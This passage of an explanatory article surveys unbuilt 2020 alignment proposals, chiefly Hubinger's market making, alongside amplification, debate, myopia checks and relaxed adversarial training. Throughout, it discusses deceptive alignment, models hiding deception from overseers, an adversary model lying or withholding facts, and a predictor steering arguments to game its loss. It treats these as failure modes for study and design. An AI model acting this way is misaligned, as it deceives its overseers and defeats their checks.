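# Alignment proposals of 2020 that were never built: market making, approval-based amplification, and amplification combined with reinforcement learning

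## What were the proposals, and what were they for?

Scalable oversight is the problem of training an AI system on tasks whose results its human supervisors cannot check unaided. Machine learning depends on a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. A program can supply the signal for Go by counting the score. A person can supply it for labelling photographs or driving a car, either by demonstrating the task or by rating the system's attempts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, drew attention to tasks for which neither a program nor a single person can supply the signal, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks, and cannot take in enough evidence to judge whether a machine has done them well.

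Developers could wait for results, but this can be slow. In the example of a public transit system, each new data point takes ten years. In practice, developers use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want, such as user-reported satisfaction. A system that optimises reported satisfaction hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

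In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the same gap with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Problems in the class P are easy to solve, and problems in the class NP have solutions that are easy to check. Training a system to imitate people resembles P, and training it on people's ratings resembles NP. But some answers contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. The rater then needs help finding it, and the helper may be wrong about it too. Amplification and debate, the two methods behind the designs discussed here, use AI systems to give the human that help during training.

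### The 2020 comparison

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* on 29 May 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. A paper version, Hubinger (2020), followed in December. He complained that researchers had mostly discussed one proposal at a time and had mostly asked whether its training objective was good, with much less attention to what a model trained on it would pursue. He assessed all eleven using the same four questions, and later that year he did the same for a twelfth proposal, his own, in *AI safety via market making*. His assessments are prose arguments, without numerical scores or experiments.

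Outer alignment is the question of whether we would want a model that fully optimised the training objective. Training on reported satisfaction fails this test, because the model that scores best may well manipulate people into saying they are satisfied.

Inner alignment is the question of whether training yields a model that pursues the training objective and not some other goal. Suppose developers reward a model for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes happens to be green. The model may learn to seek green things instead of exits, and nobody will notice until the exits change colour. In 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had distinguished the training objective, which developers specify directly, from the objective a trained model ends up with, which they do not directly control. Hubinger worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model with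 some other goal behaves well during training because good behaviour leads to deployment.

The other two criteria are training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if developers with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead. A program that learns Go by playing against itself can play as many games as its hardware allows, but a method that needs a person to judge every game is also limited by that person's time. A proposal is performance competitive if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI for. A system that only answers questions might be very useful to a chief executive but useless for jobs that need fine motor control.

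Hubinger wanted a proposal to do well on all four criteria because it is easy to do well on only two. He pointed out that doing nothing is perfectly safe but does not change what would have happened anyway.

### Amplification

Several of the eleven proposals start from amplification, in which a human H answers a question with the help of a model M. This procedure is written Amp(M). Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to give the answers that Amp(M) gives.

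In one round, adapted from an example by Christiano and colleagues, H is asked which of two transit designs a city should build. H does not know, so H asks M two sub-questions, which design would be more useful to passengers and which would cost less in total. Suppose M answers that design A serves the busiest routes much better and that design B is about a tenth cheaper. H weighs the two and answers, "Build A; the extra cost is worth it." The original question and H's final answer become a training example, and M learns to answer that question with "Build A" directly. In the next round, H can ask M the whole transit question as one sub-question of a larger problem, such as planning the city's growth.

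H judged how much passenger convenience is worth in money while combining the sub-answers, and M learns that judgement from the result, so nobody had to write down a formula for it. Christiano and colleagues say the method has no external objective because the goal is implicit in how the human splits questions and combines the answers. The splitting does not have to be clever or efficient, because Amp(M) is worth imitating if H with several copies of M does even slightly better than M alone.

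The gains compound over successive rounds. M₀ is the untrained model, and Mₙ is the model after n rounds. M₀ gives useless answers, so Amp(M₀) is in effect the human working alone, and M₁ learns to imitate one human. If the human asks two sub-questions per question and imitation is perfect, M₂ imitates a human who consults M₁ twice, which is equivalent to three humans, and M₃ is equivalent to seven. After n rounds, the model imitates a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, or 1,023 after ten rounds, although developers only ever run one layer of the tree at a time.

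If the process continues forever, it settles at a model M* for which M* = Amp(M*), meaning that a human consulting the model does no better than the model alone. Paul Christiano named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", an unbounded tree of humans who consult one another. Hubinger notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH matters because it gives people something specific to examine when they ask whether imitative amplification is outer aligned. The tree contains only humans, whom developers can choose and instruct, so the hope is that all the optimising in it comes from people and that careful people will keep it safe. People in the tree could still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. And if hard problems need flashes of insight that do not break down into sub-questions, HCH will not solve them and so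 would not be performance competitive.

### Debate, relaxed adversarial training and myopia

Two of the four unbuilt designs also draw on debate. In Irving and colleagues' version, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each model is trained to win, so it benefits from exposing flaws in its opponent's case until the dispute narrows to a point the judge can settle. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether this holds in a given setting.

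Amplification and debate mainly address outer alignment. For inner alignment, Hubinger relied on a separate component, relaxed adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves, then trains the misbehaviour away. But some dangerous inputs are impossible to construct in advance. For example, an adversary cannot easily fabricate convincing proof that the model's overseers have lost control of it, yet that may be the input on which a deceptive model would change its behaviour. Christiano relaxed the procedure by letting the adversary use a "pseudo-input", a description of an input, such as "an input that contains X". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an earlier post by Hubinger, reports two conditions that Christiano set for this to work. It must remain easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input,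 and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model does, if one exists.

In the 2020 overview this becomes an extra term in training, a penalty for the probability, as judged by an overseer, that the model would behave catastrophically. The overseer is Amp(M), so the human who inspects M has M's own help. For imitative amplification the quantity that training tries to reduce is roughly

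loss(M) = distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s answers + λ × (probability of catastrophe as judged by Amp(M)),

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Hubinger compared this with intermittent oversight, in which the human inspects the model only at intervals. By the time of an inspection the model may already have become deceptive and begun to hide the fact. A penalty that acts throughout training could steer the model away from deception before it starts. It could also backfire, since training against an inspector's verdict may produce models that pass inspection because they have become harder to read. Hubinger acknowledged that risk and left it open.

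Detecting deception directly may be too hard for any overseer, so Hubinger proposed checking for myopia, a simpler property that would rule deception out. A myopic model chooses each output by its immediate score and ignores later effects, so it has no reason to deceive its trainers now in order to act freely later. Myopia is per-step if the model optimizes only for a single output, and per-episode if it optimizes over one training episode, such as a complete debate.

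In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger preferred per-step myopia to per-episode myopia because he thought it would be considerably easier to enforce. To enforce per-step myopia, an overseer only has to detect whether the model is planning over several steps at all. Per-episode myopia permits such planning within an episode, so the overseer has to work out how far ahead the plan reaches and whether it extends into the next episode. The argument is plausible, but it assumes tools that can detect planning in a model's internal workings.

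Imitation does not guarantee myopia either. If M is rewarded for predicting Amp(M), it could make its own answers simpler and less useful, because a human who receives simple answers is easier to predict. In the transit example, M might give H a bland reply about costs so that H's final answer matches M's prediction.

### The four designs

Three of the designs come from the overview and one from the later post. Two of the names include reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

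- Market making trains one model to predict a human's final belief while a second model looks for arguments that change the prediction.
- Approval-based amplification trains M to give the answers that Amp(M) rates most highly, where imitative amplification would have M copy Amp(M)'s own answers.
- Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective trains M to imitate Amp(M) and also rewards M when the human who uses its answers does well at some task.
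- Amplification alongside reinforcement learning trains a separate agent by reward, trains M to help the human understand and predict that agent, and then discards the agent and deploys only M.

Hubinger warned readers of the overview to take each entry as a version he had selected for analysis, not as "a canonical version that their various creators or proponents would endorse." The differences can be large. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained their model by imitation, but they suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it. Hubinger treats imitation, approval and reward modelling as separate proposals and judges each one separately. His version of debate lets the debaters cross-examine earlier copies of each other and inspect each other's internals, neither of which is part of the basic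 2018 game. An objection to one of his entries may therefore not apply to the originator's idea. The warning matters less for market making, since Hubinger devised it himself.

### What counts as building one

"Built" can mean several things, and each provides evidence of a different strength. In the weakest sense, someone has argued for the design on paper by specifying the procedure and reasoning about where it would lead.

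Researchers can also simulate a design by prompting existing models. They ask one language model to forecast a person's opinion and another to write the argument that would most change the forecast. This can show whether the exchange reaches sensible conclusions. Because neither model is trained, it gives no evidence about inner alignment and very little about the cost of training.

In a toy setting, researchers run the training procedure, but on limited research tasks or with a program in place of the human. Imitative amplification reached this level in 2018, when Christiano and colleagues tried it on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program did the splitting that H would have done. The model learned the puzzles at most modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation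 per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is a good result for the training loop, which could easily have been unstable because the target changes whenever the model does. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. For debate, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports training actual language models, though still as a research experiment.

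The strongest sense of "built" is training at scale, where a developer uses the procedure as a substantial part of training a general-purpose model on broad, realistic tasks. Only training at scale seriously tests training competitiveness, because only then does the developer risk losing a lead over competitors.

Partial tests are possible at any of these levels. Hubinger's versions of all four designs include relaxed adversarial training, so an experiment that omits the catastrophe penalty tests the main training signal but not his approach to inner alignment. None of the four designs had been built in 2020. Hubinger thought that the two models in market making could probably be trained competitively by fine-tuning language models, and he called for experiments to test this.

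## How was market making meant to work?

In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, the model M predicts H's final belief, and the model Adv (short for "adversary") looks for arguments that would change that prediction. Hubinger based the design on debate, but Adv has no fixed side. It can argue for a proposition in one round and against it in the next, depending on which would change M's prediction more.

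### The yes-or-no version

The simplest version handles only yes-or-no questions. Take the proposition "The city should build transit design A". A training run on it goes like this:

1. M reads the proposition and outputs p₀, its estimate of the probability that H will assign to the proposition at the end.
2. Adv reads the proposition, asks M any questions it likes, and writes an argument.
3. The argument joins the proposition in a transcript. M reads the transcript and outputs a new prediction, p₁.
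4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing, or until the run reaches a set number of rounds.
5. H reads the whole transcript and states a probability, p*.

H makes only one judgement per run, and that judgement is used to score every prediction M made along the way.

The post originally gave Adv only M's prediction for the current transcript. Hubinger later changed this so that Adv could query M on any question and use the answers in its arguments. For example, Adv could give H the predictions from M for the cost of the track and the cost of the vehicles, and H would only have to add the two figures. This helps only if M's answers to the smaller questions are reliable.

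Training adjusts each model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. The two losses at step t are

M's loss = −p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

Adv's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

M's loss is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, and it is lowest when pₜ equals p*. Adv's loss is minus the size of the change in M's prediction, so Adv does best when its argument changes that prediction as much as possible in either direction. Neither loss depends directly on whether the proposition is true.

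Suppose M's prediction starts at 0.5. Adv argues that design A would serve the busiest routes much better, and the prediction rises to 0.8. Adv then points out that the passenger forecast for design A depends on a railway station that the city has cancelled, and the prediction drops to 0.3. A third argument doesn't change it, and H's final estimate is also 0.3.

| What M has read | M's prediction | M's loss | Adv's loss for its next argument |
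|---|---|---|---|
| The proposition | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.3 |
| The proposition and the argument about routes | 0.8 | 1.19 | −0.5 |
| The proposition, the argument and the rebuttal | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0 |

M's last prediction is exactly right but still has a loss of 0.61, the minimum when H ends up at 0.3, because H is still unsure. M's first prediction had a loss 0.08 above that minimum. Its second, made when M followed an argument that H would later discount, had a loss 0.58 above it.

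On similar questions, M will do better if its prediction stays near 0.3 after Adv gives the argument about busy routes, and better still if it predicts 0.3 before Adv has written anything. Once M can do that, Adv gets no reward for the argument, because M's prediction already accounts for the rebuttal. The argument might still mislead H for a while, but M is predicting H's belief at the end of the run.

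Developers would deploy M alone, because a fully trained M should give the final answer straight away, without the exchange of arguments. They would discard Adv, because each argument stops working once M learns to allow for it. Hubinger expected Adv to be of little use in the limit.

He left some of the implementation open. No prediction follows Adv's last argument, so developers can either give that argument a loss of zero or run M once more. Zero is enough if Adv learns by trial and reward. The extra run matters if developers instead calculate, through M, how a small change to Adv would have changed M's prediction. They also have to decide when M's predictions have settled. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ended a run when the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten predictions. They prompted existing models instead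 of training them on these losses. Holmes also left out the training steps in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*.

### Why it is called market making

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade "yes" shares, which pay one dollar if some event happens, and "no" shares, which pay one dollar if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs 50 cents, the implied probability of the event is 0.5, and a "no" share also costs 50 cents.

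Hubinger imagines a trader who can take an action that changes the event's true probability to q. The market price is p, and the trader's budget, k, is too small to move it. If q is higher than p, the trader buys "yes" shares before acting, for an expected profit of k(q − p)/p. If q is lower, the trader buys "no" shares before acting, for an expected profit of k(p − q)/(1 − p).

A trader with 100 dollars can expect to make 60 dollars by buying "yes" shares at a price of 0.5 and taking an action that raises the probability to 0.8. If the price then rises to 0.8, a trader with 100 dollars can expect to make 250 dollars by buying "no" shares, which are now cheap, and taking an action that lowers the probability to 0.3. In both cases, the trader profits most by moving the probability as far from the price as possible. Adv's loss keeps that incentive but simplifies it, since a change of 0.1 counts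 the same in either direction and at any price.

Once the price in such a market has settled, it should already reflect every available action that would move the probability a long way, including those that nobody has taken yet. Otherwise a trader could profit from one of those actions, and the price would not have settled. In market making, H's final belief takes the place of the event, and arguments take the place of the trader's actions. M sets the price, as a market maker does, and Adv is the trader. Once M's prediction has settled, it should be what H would believe after hearing all the arguments that could change H's mind. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium.

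A real training run has a limited number of rounds, so H never hears every argument. Hubinger argues that if M has converged, no single further argument should move it much, because Adv would already have used any argument that could. This assumes that Adv is good at finding arguments. If it isn't, M's prediction may settle only because Adv failed to find the arguments that would change it. Even with a strong Adv, the prediction might never settle, or might settle on something false.

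### Buying truth from a liar

While working on the design, Hubinger found that it resembled an older proposal by the researcher Katja Grace, called "How to buy a truth from a liar". In Grace's scheme, you pay an untrustworthy informant whenever their information changes your mind. Market making rewards Adv in much the same way, except that the reward depends on changes in M's prediction of H's final view.

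Christiano had concluded that Grace's scheme would not work, because an informant who cares about total earnings would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose an informant knows ten facts in favour of a proposition and ten against, and each would shift your probability for it by 0.05. If you hear them together, they cancel out and the informant earns nothing. If you hear them one at a time, alternating between the two sides, your probability moves by 0.05 twenty times, and the informant is paid for a total movement of 1.0 even though your probability ends where it started.

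Hubinger's solution is to make Adv myopic, so that it is trained to maximize only the reward for its next argument. A myopic Adv gains nothing by saving material for later, so it should present everything that pushes in its chosen direction at once. Hubinger called the need for a myopic trader "more of a feature than a bug" because he thought almost any approach to training advanced AI safely would need some form of myopia.

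But a myopic Adv can still leave out facts that point the other way. In the transit example, the argument about busy routes moves M by 0.3 on its own. If Adv includes the cancelled station in the same message, M goes from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of only 0.2. Adv therefore does better in the first round if it leaves out the station.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, describe the same problem for a seller of information. A buyer thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. One fact would raise the buyer's estimate to 40 per cent, and a second would then lower it to 20. A seller who knows both facts, and whose pay depends on how useful the information looks to the buyer at the time, earns more by revealing only the first.

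Market making has two ways to deal with this. In the next round, Adv earns 0.5 for mentioning the station, which it just left out. Over many runs, M should also learn to expect the missing fact, after which the one-sided argument should stop earning Adv a reward. Both work only if Adv can find the missing fact and the run lasts long enough for Adv to use it.

### Questions with open answers

A model that only gives the probability of "yes" has limited use, especially since it will sometimes be wrong and cannot explain its answers. Hubinger therefore extended the design to questions with any kind of answer. In this version, M outputs a probability distribution over all the replies H might write at the end. A language model can do this easily because it already assigns probabilities to text.

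If the question is what the city should do about transport, M might put 50 per cent on replies favouring design A, 30 per cent on replies favouring design B, and 20 per cent on replies that recommend waiting for better passenger figures. M scores well if it gave a high probability to the reply that H finally writes. Adv scores well if its argument changes M's distribution so much that the old distribution predicts the new one poorly. After training, developers can sample answers from M, including the reasons H would give for them.

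Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different extension that covers any decision, and they describe it as a generalisation of market making. Several copies of one model take turns adding information, and after each addition the human notes what they would now decide. The process stops when the next copy predicts that anything it could add would earn less reward than saying nothing. The human then looks back with all the information and estimates how much each addition improved the decision. Each copy's reward is the estimated improvement from its addition minus the addition's cost.

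This rule gives very different rewards from Hubinger's loss in the transit example. Suppose H's own beliefs went from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.3, and that cross-entropy measures how good each belief was. Leaving out costs, the argument about routes gets −0.50 because it made H's belief worse, and the rebuttal gets +0.58. Under Hubinger's loss, Adv would have earned 0.3 and 0.5, so it would have been rewarded for misleading M as well as for correcting it. The new rule also removes the reason to split information into small pieces, because the rewards always add up to the total improvement from the first belief to the last, 0.08 in this case, however many steps there were.

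Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the rule has its own weakness. They argue that, in equilibrium, the first copy will offer only information that no later copy can gain by adding to, and every later copy will stay silent. If a correct claim has a misleading rebuttal that takes little effort to make, but answering that rebuttal takes a great deal, the first copy will withhold the claim because defending it would take too much effort. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not train a model with these rewards.

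### Cross-examination and oversight

Nothing described so far stops Adv from lying. Hubinger's safeguard is cross-examination, which he takes from his version of debate. In market making, each argument comes with a saved copy of Adv from when it wrote that argument. Adv can later question the saved copy or examine its internal workings with transparency tools.

For example, Adv might support design A with an invented passenger survey, and M's prediction might rise from 0.5 to 0.8. In the next round, Adv asks the saved copy how many people took part and gets contradictory answers. Adv reports this, which gives H reason to ignore the survey, and M's prediction falls back to about 0.5. Adv earns about 0.3 for exposing its own lie. If this happens often enough, M should learn that H will end up ignoring such lies, and they will stop affecting its predictions.

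This works only for lies that Adv can detect, and it does nothing to make M, the model that developers would deploy, honest. Hubinger added a term to M's loss, based on relaxed adversarial training, that penalises M if it does not appear myopic. The overseer is again Amp(M). Adv's loss gets a similar term with the same overseer, meant to stop Adv from giving out its information in small pieces.

Although M only makes predictions, it still has to be checked for myopia, because Adv receives those predictions before it writes and they can influence what it writes. M could therefore make a prediction that leads Adv towards arguments whose effect on H is easy to predict. Hubinger wanted M to behave like a "counterfactual oracle", a model that predicts what would happen if its prediction had no influence.

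He expected this oversight to improve during training because M would become better at assisting H. For that to happen, many of the training questions would have to be about the behaviour and inner workings of AI models. But a deceptive M could mislead H while helping with the inspection.

### Hubinger's case for the design

Hubinger thought there was a reasonably strong argument that market making is at least as outer aligned as debate. In a debate, the judge hears the best case for each of two positions, which is enough for a yes-or-no question, but an open question can have many plausible answers. If one debater defends design A and the other defends design B, neither has much reason to argue that the city should wait for better figures. Adv can raise that option whenever it would change M's prediction, so M's final answer should be closer to what H would think after hearing everything.

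For the same reason, he expected market making to be at least as performance competitive as debate, although both produce a system that only answers questions. He acknowledged a serious problem with both, which is that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, and he hoped that cross-examination would help.

Market making makes inner alignment harder in one respect, because developers have to align two different models. Hubinger thought its most important advantage for inner alignment was that it is compatible with per-step myopia, which he considered easier to enforce than per-episode myopia. Debate can require myopia only per episode, because a debater has to plan several turns ahead to win. In market making, Adv receives a separate score for each argument. M is scored only after H's final judgement, but it makes one prediction at a time and never needs to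 plan ahead.

Hubinger did not count the overseer as a major advantage of market making, because developers could add one to debate too. He noted that most forms of amplification could also use checks for per-step myopia. He thought market making might still be the better choice because it seemed more competitive than imitative amplification and more outer aligned than approval-based amplification, but he made this comparison in a footnote and did not argue for it there.

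## Would market making settle on true answers?

M's settled prediction is useful only if it is true, or at least close to what a well-informed person would believe. Gho and colleagues are hopeful about this, and describe market making as turning the search for truth into an equilibrium of incentives, whereas debate remains a contest of persuasion. Readers who commented on the original post, *AI safety via market making*, were less sure. They questioned whether the method could handle hard questions, whether training would settle at all, and whether a settled answer would be correct.

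### Hard questions and short transcripts

One commenter argued that market making could answer fewer questions than debate, because H has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments in the transcript, while in a debate H only has to tell which of two arguments is better.

The commenter put this in terms of complexity classes. Market making would handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, while debate would handle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player in a game can force a win. A short list of moves can't prove this, because a winning plan needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. But two perfect players can show which of them can force a win by playing a single game.

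The commenter's example was adding up a list when H can only add two numbers at a time. The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 adds up to 31. In a debate, the honest debater says that the total is 31 because the first half comes to 9 and the second to 22. The opponent, who claims 32, has to dispute one of the halves and says that the second comes to 23. The honest debater splits that half into 14 (from 5 and 9) and 8 (from 2 and 6). The opponent has to dispute one of these sums too and claims that 2 and 6 make 9, which H can see is false. Eight numbers take three rounds of splitting, and a million take only 20.

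The commenter said that in market making, H has no reason to trust Adv's claim about half of the list. H therefore has to go through all seven additions, or 999,999 for a list of a million. If developers keep the transcripts as short as in debate, market making can answer fewer questions and is less performance competitive. If they allow much longer transcripts, it is less training competitive.

### Hubinger's reply

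Hubinger replied that Adv can use M's own predictions in its arguments. In his solution, H listens to only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the argument is that the total is that number. For a longer list, the argument is that M predicts 9 for the first half and 22 for the second, and that 9 + 22 = 31. H checks the addition and trusts M's predictions for the two halves.

Suppose M predicts the right totals for the two halves, 9 and 22, but predicts 30 for the whole list. Adv cites the two totals, H concludes that the whole list adds up to 31, and Adv earns a reward for changing M's prediction. Training therefore pushes M towards predicting 31 from the start, after which no argument that H accepts will change its prediction. In the same way, M's answers for the halves depend on its answers for pairs, and its answers for pairs depend on single numbers, which H can read directly.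 Hubinger concluded that a fully trained M would give the right total immediately, however long the list.

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended the argument from sums to computer programs and claimed that market making could reach R, the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in a finite time, however long. Adv outputs an argument that one step takes the program from its current state to a new state, and that M predicts "yes" from there. H checks that step and trusts M for the rest. When only one step remains, H can check the answer directly, so correct answers should spread backwards from the program's last step to its first.

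The contents of the program's memory may be too long for H to read. Hubinger's proof for R therefore lets H use pointers, which refer to a text without containing it. Without pointers, he could prove only that market making reaches EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In that version, each of Adv's arguments concerns one memory cell at one step. Nobody could follow a program for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but H can read the number of any one step, which has at most 31 digits.

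His list gave the following results, all of them lower bounds. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

| Proposal | Class it reaches |
|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification | PSPACE |
| Market making | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification with pointers | R |
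| Market making with pointers | R |

Market making's advantage over ordinary imitative amplification lasted six days, until Hubinger used nearly the same proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* to show that imitative amplification also reaches EXP without pointers.

These results depend on what "reaching" a class means. Hubinger's definition requires that, for every problem in the class, H has some manageable policy under which any M with the lowest possible loss answers correctly. H does not have to be able to check the answers. Hubinger noted that if you count only the problems H could verify without assuming perfect play, debate reaches only NP. On that measure, debate loses the advantage the commenter had claimed for it.

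A reader of the complexity post objected that nobody can build a machine that solves such hard problems in practice, so nobody can build the optimal models in the proofs. A safety argument that assumes optimal models therefore gives no assurance about the models people will actually train. Hubinger answered that the proofs were something like analogies, useful for seeing how powerful each proposal is in theory. Another reader found them less convincing than the original proof for debate. This reader thought two debaters really might narrow a dispute to one point, but did not expect any of the proposals to work in practice by stepping through a program.

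Later research on debate addressed part of this objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem directly would take. Hubinger's proofs for market making do not limit the models' computation in this way.

### Circular support and compounding errors

The commenter who raised the summing example was not satisfied with Hubinger's reply, because H would be trusting M on questions H could not check. Early in training, many of M's answers would be wrong. Adv could cite one, H could accept it, and H's mistaken conclusion would become M's next training target.

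Sums avoid the worst of this because each half is smaller than the whole, and the splitting ends with numbers that H can see. Other arguments can be circular. Suppose M predicts that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2. Adv can support either claim by citing the other, and H can confirm that each equation follows from the other, even though both are false. The commenter asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where H can check the rearrangement but not the arithmetic. In the transit example, M might predict high passenger numbers because fares will be low, and low fares because passenger numbers will be high.

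Hubinger thought that H could, at least in theory, insist on smaller and smaller sub-questions for any claim that a computer can work out. The commenter compared this to saying that H could, in theory, write down a perfect reward function, which people would not manage in practice. But the commenter allowed that circles might not matter, because there are usually many ways to argue for the truth, and M is unlikely to be wrong about all of them in a way that supports the same false answer. Both Hubinger and the commenter wanted to see experiments.

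Another participant thought that H would only need to find arguments from simpler cases more convincing than other arguments, not follow a strict policy. This makes sense if H knows that a partly trained M is more reliable on simple cases. Correct answers would then "creep up" from the simple cases to the hard ones. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the same participant accepted that many other questions have no obvious simpler cases, and nobody in the thread suggested any for a question about transport policy.

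Amplification has the same weakness. A person in the HCH tree who needs 100 + 100 might ask a second person for 2 × 100, and the second might ask a third for 100 + 100. The third has nobody left to consult and says 150. Adding more people doesn't help if they keep rephrasing the question. Hubinger agreed that HCH could then settle on more than one answer, and that whatever selected among them might have a lot of power over the result. The commenter thought debate would do better, because a debate sets out a whole line of argument and the opponent can point out circular reasoning if the circle is short.

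Ordinary mistakes are a problem even when no argument is circular. A commenter pointed out that the larger a question is, the more likely M is to have made a mistake somewhere in the chain of smaller answers it depends on, and training may then fail to reward the correct answer. The list of eight numbers depends on 14 smaller answers. If M gets each of them wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, it gets all 14 right 87 per cent of the time. A list of 1,024 numbers depends on 2,046 smaller answers, and the chance that M gets them all right is about one in a billion.

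Hubinger replied that his proof establishes the smaller answers one level at a time rather than assuming they are right, and that its guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited training data. That is a fair defence of the proof, but real training stops well before the limit. Some problems can tolerate errors. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that a single AI can prove a result to a verifier, without an opponent, if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the supporting answers were wrong. An exact sum fails this condition, since an error in one half changes the total.

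### Whether training would settle

Hubinger's solution to the summing problem also needs H to ignore every other kind of argument. The commenter described how Adv might exploit an H who didn't. Suppose 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. Adv picks two of the largest, 20 and 30, but tells H that it picked them at random, so the total should be about 2,500. If this changes H's answer even slightly, Adv has an incentive to say it, and M can no longer predict H's answer correctly by giving the true total.

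Hubinger answered that Adv would have no lasting incentive to use the trick if some other argument could change H's mind back. The commenter pointed out that the other argument has to fit in the transcript too. Hubinger thought it could be very short, since Adv could report that M predicts "no" when asked whether the sample should convince H. This again works only if H can trust M.

The commenter then gave an example in which Adv does better if M never settles on the truth. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins show heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but H sees only the coins that Adv reveals, one in each of ten rounds. H estimates the number of heads by counting the heads revealed so far and adding half the number of hidden coins. This method is sensible if H knows nothing about the hidden coins and assumes that Adv picks at random.

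Each coin moves H's estimate by 0.5, up for heads and down for tails. After ten random coins, H has seen about 6 heads and adds 495 for the 990 hidden coins, giving an estimate of about 501. M can determine that the true number is 600, but it is trained to predict H's estimate, so it learns to output 501. M can't predict which coin Adv will reveal next, so each coin changes its prediction by nearly 0.5 on average, and Adv earns that much every round. If M predicted 600 throughout, Adv would earn nothing.

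More rounds might not solve the problem. If the run is long enough for Adv to show every coin, H could end up with the right count, but Adv could choose at random whether to reveal a coin or say nothing. M could not then predict exactly how much H will see. The commenter suspected that the process might be stable only when Adv randomises like this, and M would then give the true answer only some of the time. H could follow a policy that prevents this, but the commenter did not think people could find one for every question.

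Hubinger said that this kind of Adv is not myopic in the sense he intended. Withholding coins benefits Adv only because its general policy affects what M learns to expect. A myopic Adv would take M as it is and choose whatever moves M most now. He compared this to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its action would cause. He also argued that an Adv that considers its policy's effect on M could be deceptive, so developers would need to rule it out regardless of the coin problem.

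When the commenter asked how to train the system, Hubinger suggested starting with policy gradient methods, which adjust a model to make its better-scoring outputs more likely. With each argument scored separately, these methods would not push Adv away from the myopia he wanted, but they would not guarantee it either. He relied on relaxed adversarial training and cross-examination for that guarantee, and said it was "still pretty unknown" whether they would work.

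The commenter thought the design breaks at this point. The commenter guessed that training would not lead M to output the true number of heads, even with unlimited data and an infinitely large model. Debate has an advantage here because one debater's gain is the other's loss, and the commenter believed one could prove that self-play reaches an equilibrium. Market making does not fit the standard frameworks, because training treats each of Adv's arguments separately even though each one changes what Adv sees next. The commenter talked about writing a small program to test the coin example.

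The objection still has some force if Adv is myopic in exactly Hubinger's sense. Once M predicts 600 and no argument changes that prediction, every argument earns zero, so Adv has no incentive to keep giving H the arguments that lead to 600. If Adv starts to say something else, H's final answer may change, and M's prediction will follow. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger avoids this by giving H a policy that leaves only one stable answer, which is much easier to do for a computer program than for a transit plan.

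An M that planned ahead might also steer Adv towards arguments that make H overconfident. M's lowest possible loss is 0.61 if H's final probability is 0.3, but 0.20 if one-sided arguments leave it at 0.95.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies a similar incentive in forecasters who advise on decisions. Suppose a city wants its tram line finished on time. Contractor A has a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time, and contractor B has a 25 per cent chance. If the forecaster is honest, the city hires A, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20 per cent chance, the city hires B, whose failure is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56.

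Hudson trained small models in a simulation of this problem, with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let training take account of how each prediction affected the decision. The models became better at predicting the results of whichever action the decision-maker took, but worse at predicting results across all the actions, and the decisions stopped improving. Scoring two predictors against each other, so that one could gain only if the other lost, removed the incentive, and both the predictions and the decisions improved. Hudson's proof covers predictions about alternative actions, so it would not automatically apply to M, whose predictions influence an adversary's arguments.

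### Settled but false

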